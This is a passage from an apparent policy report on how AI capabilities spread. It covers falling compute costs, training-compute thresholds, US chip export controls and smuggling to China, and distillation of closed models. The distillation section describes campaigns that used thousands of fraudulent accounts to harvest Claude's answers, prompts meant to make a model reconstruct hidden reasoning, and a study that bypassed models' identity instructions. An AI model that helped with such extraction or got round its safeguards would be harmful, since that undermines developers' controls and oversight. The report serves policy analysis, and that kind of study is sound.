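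The few training costs that can be compared over time fit that range. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of 3.8-fold a year. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year.

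### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training lets more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives everyone, including the richest developers, more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe had drawn this distinction for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), and Pilz and colleagues applied it to compute.

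They illustrate it with a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can build a model with some capability X. As training gets cheaper, the large company becomes able to build one, then the firm, and finally the individual. By the time the individual can, the large company has moved on to more capable models.

Dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in a few large companies, where a government can find them, and spread later. These companies have also been increasing their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training has grown 3.5-fold a year, which widens their lead over anyone whose budget stays the same.

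Defenders benefit from that lead when a better model can undo what a weaker one does. A company with the best model can look for software flaws before attackers with last year's model find them. The lead may help less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The lead also shrinks on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because the leaders can't improve much while everyone else catches up.

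The simple version of the model assumes that everyone learns of new algorithms at the same time. In practice the leading companies keep many of them secret, which slows the access effect. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023. The simple version also assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves, which makes it underestimate how fast capabilities spread. Someone who downloads published weights avoids paying for training, and those weights trail the frontier in general ability by only a few months. Capabilities therefore spread more slowly through falling training costs than through published weights. Falling costs still matter most to the infeasibility premise, because they would continue even if governments stopped every release and theft.

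### Why compute thresholds wear out

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass that threshold. At the two estimated rates of algorithmic progress, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with between a ninth and a twenty-third of the compute, which would put the new model well below the threshold. To keep covering models that capable, the EU would have to cut the threshold tenfold every two to three years. This arithmetic is the basis for Toner's claim that rules aimed at a fixed capability become more intrusive over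 time.

At the same time, the threshold covers more and more of the leading models, because their training compute has grown fivefold a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 for this reason. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to watch the frontier, but it would exempt still more of the models that can do what frontier models did a few years ago, so one threshold cannot both single out the frontier and cover a fixed capability for long.

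Lowering the threshold could block legitimate work. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) simulated the computing needed for disinformation, spear phishing, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns modeled on real cases. It compared this with the needs of ordinary work such as transcribing calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems. Every ordinary job needed more computing than the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also have stopped the legitimate users. However, these are not the catastrophic attacks that most supporters of central control worry about, and an attack on a power grid may need a far larger model.

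Training-compute thresholds have two other weaknesses, unrelated to falling costs. First, Ansari notes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. Second, developers can now improve a model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and a training threshold misses this gain because the extra compute is used when the model runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such reasoning models was worth as much as a 10-fold increase in basic training compute.

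### Running a model, and running it at scale

Once somebody has published a model, an attacker has to pay only to run it. This cost has fallen much faster than the cost of training. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

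The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of computing falls more slowly than the price.

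Other measures give much lower rates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, indexed the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. Zhu's index follows the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that is good enough. A criminal with little money would presumably choose that model, so their figure is the better guide to access. The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another, from a harder competition. It also cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that prices at a fixed level of performance may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level.

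An attacker who fears that a cloud company will notice him can run a model at home. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from 2025, is that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 can run models that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This lag is much shorter than Toner's couple of years or Buterin's five. But Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

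In Puri's data on more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for a modest test score fell about 10-fold in a year. A gaming card can run a model with perhaps 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has. At that rate, a model of the same ability would fit on a gaming card after about two years, which is close to Toner's figure. This assumes that the size needed for hard skills falls as quickly as it does for the easier ones in Puri's data, which nobody has shown.

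Running thousands or millions of copies at once, however, takes a data center. The largest known data center has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents if they all ran on cheap models. A government that wants to stop others from running AI on this scale can count chips and buildings, and its task doesn't get harder as quickly as keeping one capable model from one person does.

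Many attacks don't need that scale. Puri estimates that ten V100s, an old chip model, would supply more than enough computing for any of the campaigns he simulated and would cost thousands of dollars second-hand on eBay. Once the weights are public, controlling computing power can do little to prevent attacks like these.

### From $100 million to $100,000

Suppose that in January 2027 it costs $100 million to train a model with some dangerous ability, and that nobody publishes or leaks one. The cost has to fall 1,000-fold to reach $100,000. This takes log(1,000) divided by the log of the yearly fall, which is 6.3 years if the cost falls 3-fold a year and 2.7 years if it falls 13-fold. The table also shows the 4.2-fold rate that follows from the estimate by Ho and colleagues and the recent improvement in chips.

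| Yearly fall in cost | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | February 2029 | March 2031 | April 2033 |
| 4.2-fold | August 2028 | March 2030 | October 2031 |
| 13-fold | November 2027 | October 2028 | September 2029 |

The 3-fold and 4.2-fold rows are the better guides to training costs. The 13-fold rate comes from the cost of running models and is included only as a warning of what would happen if training costs began to fall as fast. All three rows leave out salaries, failed experiments and the skill needed to manage a large training run, so a group with exactly $100,000 would have to wait longer.

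The same arithmetic shows how long a leaky control can delay an attacker. If a rule makes compute ten times as expensive for him, for instance by forcing him onto the black market, it delays him by 25 months when the cost of a fixed capability falls 3-fold each year, and by 11 months when it falls 13-fold. The hypothetical electric utilities that needed 24 months to replace their systems could finish in time in the first case but not in the second. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay from each control, but the delay can still be useful, provided that the attacker has to train the model himself.

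### Scores, attacks and scale

None of Roodman and Bye's five tests involves breaking into a computer or growing a virus. A multiple-choice biology exam measures some of the knowledge an attacker would need, but the attacker would also have to plan, work with their hands and recover from mistakes. Even the best models do worse on real work than their scores suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's general index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

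Small, cheap models probably fall further short of their test performance on long tasks than larger, more expensive models do. AISI's results suggest this, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long network attack than on the short exercises. Price estimates are also distorted when test questions leak into training data. When Zhu removed the tests that showed signs of leakage, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by two-thirds. A 13-fold fall in the price of a given test score is therefore compatible with a much slower fall in the price of a successful attack.

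Gundlach and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that small developers benefit from better algorithms as much as large ones. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and combining them saved less than the product of their separate effects. The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attribute 88 percent of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data, both of which help mainly in large training runs.

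They conclude that progress for small developers has been far slower than people assumed, perhaps only 20-fold in a decade for runs of 10^16 operations. But a run of that size is a billionth of the EU's threshold, and a gaming card can finish it within minutes. The finding is less reassuring for a capability that once needed a huge run, because the transformer saved the most computation on those. It does suggest that the fall in cost may slow as the necessary run gets smaller, because later algorithms like the transformer would save less on a smaller run. It also suggests that progress comes in rare jumps, so a smooth yearly rate may be too high or too low. The experiments used tiny models and cover no innovations after 2023, so the current rate remains uncertain.

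If the best algorithms show an advantage only in large runs, developers need a lot of compute to discover them. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Restrictions on chips would then both deny computing power to the countries they target and slow those countries' search for ways to need less of it.

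## United States chip export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions are meant to slow Chinese companies and the Chinese military, not terrorists. But the companies that need these chips also publish the strongest open-weight models, so slowing them also delays the point at which anyone can download a model with a given capability.

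### Why chips are easier to control than models

Ansari gives three reasons governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Computing power is detectable because large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip. Officials can also measure it by counting the operations a chip performs.

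The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

A smuggler also has to move many chips to achieve much, whereas a single copy of a model's weights contains the whole model. The American company xAI, for example, had computing power equal to roughly 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025.

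Ansari points out that export controls depend on three abilities that they do not themselves provide: checking who uses a chip after it is sold, noticing when someone diverts it through a third country, and stopping a restricted customer from renting equivalent computing power.

### The rules and their reversals

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule in October 2022, requiring a license to export chips above certain performance thresholds to China. Nvidia began selling China slightly weaker chips, and in October 2023 the bureau tightened the thresholds to cover them. It also began requiring licenses for chips going to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* describes as still fully in force. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which stayed within the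 new limits.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and it covered the weights of some closed models as well as chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* notes that exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, and for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

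The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that it allowed them again three months later. By then Beijing had its own objections and restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such licenses with case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that U.S. customers would not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China would not exceed half of those to U.S. customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use them remotely. The chips traveled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25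 percent tariff.

Few H200s reached China at first. Forkast reports that US officials approved sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but the deals stalled while Beijing decided whether to allow them. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On the US side, Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

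Deliveries picked up in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products in the third quarter and then stopped.

The same week, the bureau issued its strictest rule in years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, counted across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's computing among several sites. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and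 Brazil also need a license, with an exception for American companies. The rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The bureau said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, calls this unprecedented and takes it as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had pushed for action for months while Commerce obstructed it.

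Two bills in Congress would go further. The Remote Access Security Act would write control over rented chips into law, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. Only Congress could repeal these laws, whereas an administration can quickly withdraw its own rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How many chips smugglers moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) thought in late 2023 that chip smuggling was still fairly small. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from known cases, drawing each uncertain quantity at random many times. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found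 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and gives chip quantities in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would perform as many operations per second. It estimates the same flow of chips at both its source and its destination.

The first estimate starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced that assumption. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

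For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in the market inside China by the chips each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. The median was 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged chips behind the first estimate, and the Megaspeed case is in dispute. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in a late 2025 audit. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips in other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all of its chips are where they should be, the alleged total falls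 by more than a third. Epoch AI allowed for this possibility, and its second estimate doesn't depend on the case.

Trade records provide independent evidence of chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain that way. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers and also concluded that restricted chips were still reaching Chinese users.

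Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s provide about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The global share makes that nearly true from the company's point of view, but the smuggled chips are a large part of China's supply.

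### Prosecutions, budgets and tracking

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and others with diverting about $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment alleges that $510 million of them reached China within two months in 2025 and suggests that most of the rest did too. Singapore has charged three men in a case involving $390 million of servers. The chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner there, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Convictions so far involve much smaller quantities. In one of the few cases with a guilty plea, the defendants moved the equivalent of fewer than 2,000 H100s.

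The bureau has little money for this work. CNAS reports that its enforcement budget fell in real terms even as its duties grew after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million, while the bureau spent $55 million in a year on enforcing export controls. Its whole budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked for $313 million for 2026. A 25 percent tariff on one quarter of H200 sales would raise about $600 million, or three times the 2025 budget.

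CNAS also proposes that chip companies add software that would let an owner prove a chip is not in China. The bureau could require regular proof as a condition of each export license. That requirement could have settled the Megaspeed dispute, in which Nvidia had to send people to warehouses to look for servers. Investigators would also know which exporter had sold a missing chip.

More ambitious tracking is further away. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter and report their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Proof of location also doesn't prevent remote rental, since a company in Beijing can use a chip that never leaves its recorded location.

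### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in another country as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was Chinese. Megaspeed, for example, bought servers, put them in data centers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others.

This route grew quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's rented capacity abroad at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the bureau began to map the practice in August, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

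Supply was tightening even before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese, and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market. Meanwhile, three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

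The November rule depends on what the exporter knows. A data center can hide its customers behind intermediaries, as smugglers have done, but a rented chip stays in a country where an inspector may be able to visit it. It is too early to know how well the rule works.

### Approved sales and smuggling in the same units

Whether smuggling or approved sales brought more computing power into China depends on the unit used. China legally imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. That was close to 1.5 million chips but only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, because each H20 performs about 15 percent as many operations as an H100. The yearly rates below assume that H20 sales lasted 15 months. The smuggling figures are Epoch AI's medians, and the H200 figure is Grunewald's estimate of what had entered mainland China by early November.

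| Route | Period | Chips per year | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales | 2024 to April 2025 | 1.2 million | 175,000 |
| Smuggling | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| Smuggling | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Licensed H200 sales | December 2025 to November 2026 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Legal sales involved far more chips than smuggling, but the two supplied about equal computing power in 2024. Smuggling supplied much more in 2025, when buyers turned to Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell chips. The H20 is better at running models than the last column suggests, because running a model depends heavily on fast memory. That is probably why CNAS found that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 but only 6 percent of the capacity for running models.

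The figure of 40,000 H200s may understate how many China bought. If $2.4 billion had paid for only that many, each chip would have cost $60,000, more than the $50,000 that one smuggler reportedly charged for an H100. More likely, many of the chips never entered the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

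If all ten companies approved by the US government had similar allowances and used them fully, they could have bought a million H200s, which is more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. Beijing turned down most of that computing power.

Rental, which is legal, may have been larger than either. Chinese companies had access to an estimated 1 million rented H100-equivalents during 2026, more computing power than smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. Because the rental estimate covers all capacity in use during the year, it doesn't belong in a table of yearly additions. Grunewald calculates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

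### China's share and the small lag in quality

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been falling. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points, and overseas rental on the scale reported for 2026 would add at most 4 or 5 more. Even including both, China had the use of roughly an eighth of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly finds from customs records that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States.

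Chinese developers say they are short of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had always been the ban on these chips, not money. Other founders blame the shortage for a lag of about two years. Black-market prices and the rush to rent chips abroad are better evidence of a shortage than these statements, since companies wouldn't pay such premiums if they had enough chips.

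Yet the best Chinese models trail the frontier by only a few months. A developer with one-seventh of its American rivals' computing power, the ratio between the two countries' shares since 2022, would be 21 months behind if the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell 3-fold a year. That is close to the founders' two years but several times the measured lag.

One reason is that a national shortage need not limit the best developers. A country with an eighth of the world's chips can still supply one company with enough for a large training run, and that company can rent any more it needs. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centers abroad. Financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned servers inside China, but the company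 disputes this.

For a company that can get the chips, the control works more like a tax. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. If costs fall 3-fold a year, that premium is equivalent to a delay of four to eight months, which is much closer to the lag testers observe. The match may be a coincidence, because copying from American models also shortens the lag and differences in talent could lengthen or shorten it.

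The chip shortage shows more clearly in how many people can use Chinese models than in how good the models are. Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing power of the largest one in the United States. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower prices must account for some of the gap. The controls have therefore done more to limit the scale of Chinese AI than to keep any one capability out of reach. This makes them less useful against misuse, since many attacks with a downloaded model don't need a large data center.

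### A wider gap or a stronger Huawei

Supporters of the controls point to the gap between Chinese and American supplies of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States in 2026. He says Huawei's newest chip is still weaker than Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. CNAS found that of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was public, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

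Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang has made this argument for years, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. Nvidia's share of that market has fallen from about 90 percent to less than 60 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025. Beijing's refusal of most H200s is also consistent with the critics' argument. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

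Both accounts can be true, because market share is a poor measure of computing power when the domestic chips are so much weaker. It is less clear whether selling China more Nvidia chips would have held Huawei back. Beijing kept promoting domestic chips after Washington relaxed its rules, so that policy no longer depends on the ban. But the ban and its reversals may have persuaded Chinese officials that they could not rely on American supply.

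Huawei also seems to be limited by manufacturing capacity and memory rather than by demand. If it can already sell every AI chip it makes, a ban on Nvidia's chips cannot raise its output much in the short run, although higher prices would give it more to spend on research. Separate American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment and memory cap its output, and those could stay in place whatever the United States decided about selling finished chips.

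## Distillation and theft of closed models

Others can gain a model's capabilities even if the company that built it keeps the weights private. A thief can copy the weights, or another developer can send the model a large number of requests and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Distillation also weakens chip controls, because a developer who can learn from a stronger model's answers needs less computing power to reach the same level of capability.

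AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. The dispute is over developers who distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

### The campaigns against American models

The most detailed accusation by a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

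Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. They concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as writing code and operating other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which gave it grades for training its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

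OpenAI complained to a House committee about DeepSeek the same month. Just Security reports that Google had seen a rise in similar attempts against Gemini over the previous year. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers had already noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a June 10 letter to US lawmakers. Reuters saw the letter and reported, in a story carried by Euronext, that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts, such as the same narrow kind of request repeated many times.

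In a joint advisory on September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA added their own accusations against Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that they accused Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

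### Attribution and denials

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests. It says some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It adds that the timing of MiniMax's requests fit the company's product plans, and that other American companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. An investigator would want this kind of evidence, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it.

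Resellers make the counts harder to interpret. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market that also serves Chinese professors, students and programmers, at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. Some resellers can charge so little partly because they sell records of their customers' exchanges to AI developers. The published totals could therefore understate what a company obtained, because it may hold many Claude answers that it never requested, or overstate it, because some of the traffic through a suspicious network comes from ordinary customers.

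Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that the company did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times either. The article's rebuttal comes from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

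China's Commerce Ministry has twice responded on the industry's behalf. In its July statement on the accusations against Moonshot, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, the ministry said that there was no evidence, that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones to be explained by copying, and that many American companies distill Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

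The ministry's argument about timing has some force in the case of Fable 5. The US government restricted the model in June and lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot therefore had about two weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them, unless it had collected them before the restrictions began. The argument is weaker against distillation in general, because Anthropic says Moonshot had been collecting answers from earlier Claude models for months.

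### How much ability survives

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of the clearest experiments on distillation. DeepSeek trained a small open model from Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own, much larger R1. The small model then solved 73 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 80 percent for R1, and scored 62 percent on PhD-level science questions, compared with 72 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, the model solved only 47 percent of the mathematics problems.

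Distillation can work with far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with a Gemini model's reasoning and answers. After training, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 15 of 30 competition problems, up from 8. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were less than 1 percent of the total Anthropic reported in February, but they could therefore have mattered more than that share suggests.

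But the new model learns mainly what its examples cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) had shown this by training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated these models about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of particular skills showed little improvement except on tasks well represented in the examples. The later experiments also gave the small model the stronger model's full written reasoning. Companies often hide that reasoning or show only a summary, so DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reconstruct it.

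Distillation on the reported scale also cannot replace most of a model's training. Even if each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case ran to 20,000 tokens, a high estimate, the campaign would have produced 576 billion tokens. Moonshot trained the basic version of Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, about 27 times as many. A developer still has to carry out that first, expensive stage itself. Stolen answers help most in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and carry out long tasks and a few good examples can have a large effect.

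Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits is consistent with this, if The Decoder is right that Claude's safeguards kept answers about building exploits out of Kimi K3's training data.

Distillation from Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain GLM-5.3's skill at building complete attacks, because only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have developed the skill itself, perhaps as a side effect of training GLM-5.3 to write better code, or the model may have learned part of it from GPT-5.5. If a Chinese company can reach this level without answers from the model it is catching up with, preventing distillation will not stop it from gaining the capability.

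Chinese researchers have found more direct traces of copying. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who bypassed models' instructions about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation, but the public internet contains a great deal of text written by American models, which a developer can collect unintentionally. DeepSeek gave that explanation in 2025 when it denied having trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI.

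People can also use accusations of distillation to explain away independent progress. Anthropic argues that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that people who don't know this wrongly conclude that export controls have failed. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses. Its evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers is much stronger than its evidence of how much the answers helped. Measuring how much they helped would require training the same model with and without those answers, which only the accused companies could do.

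### What countermeasures have achieved

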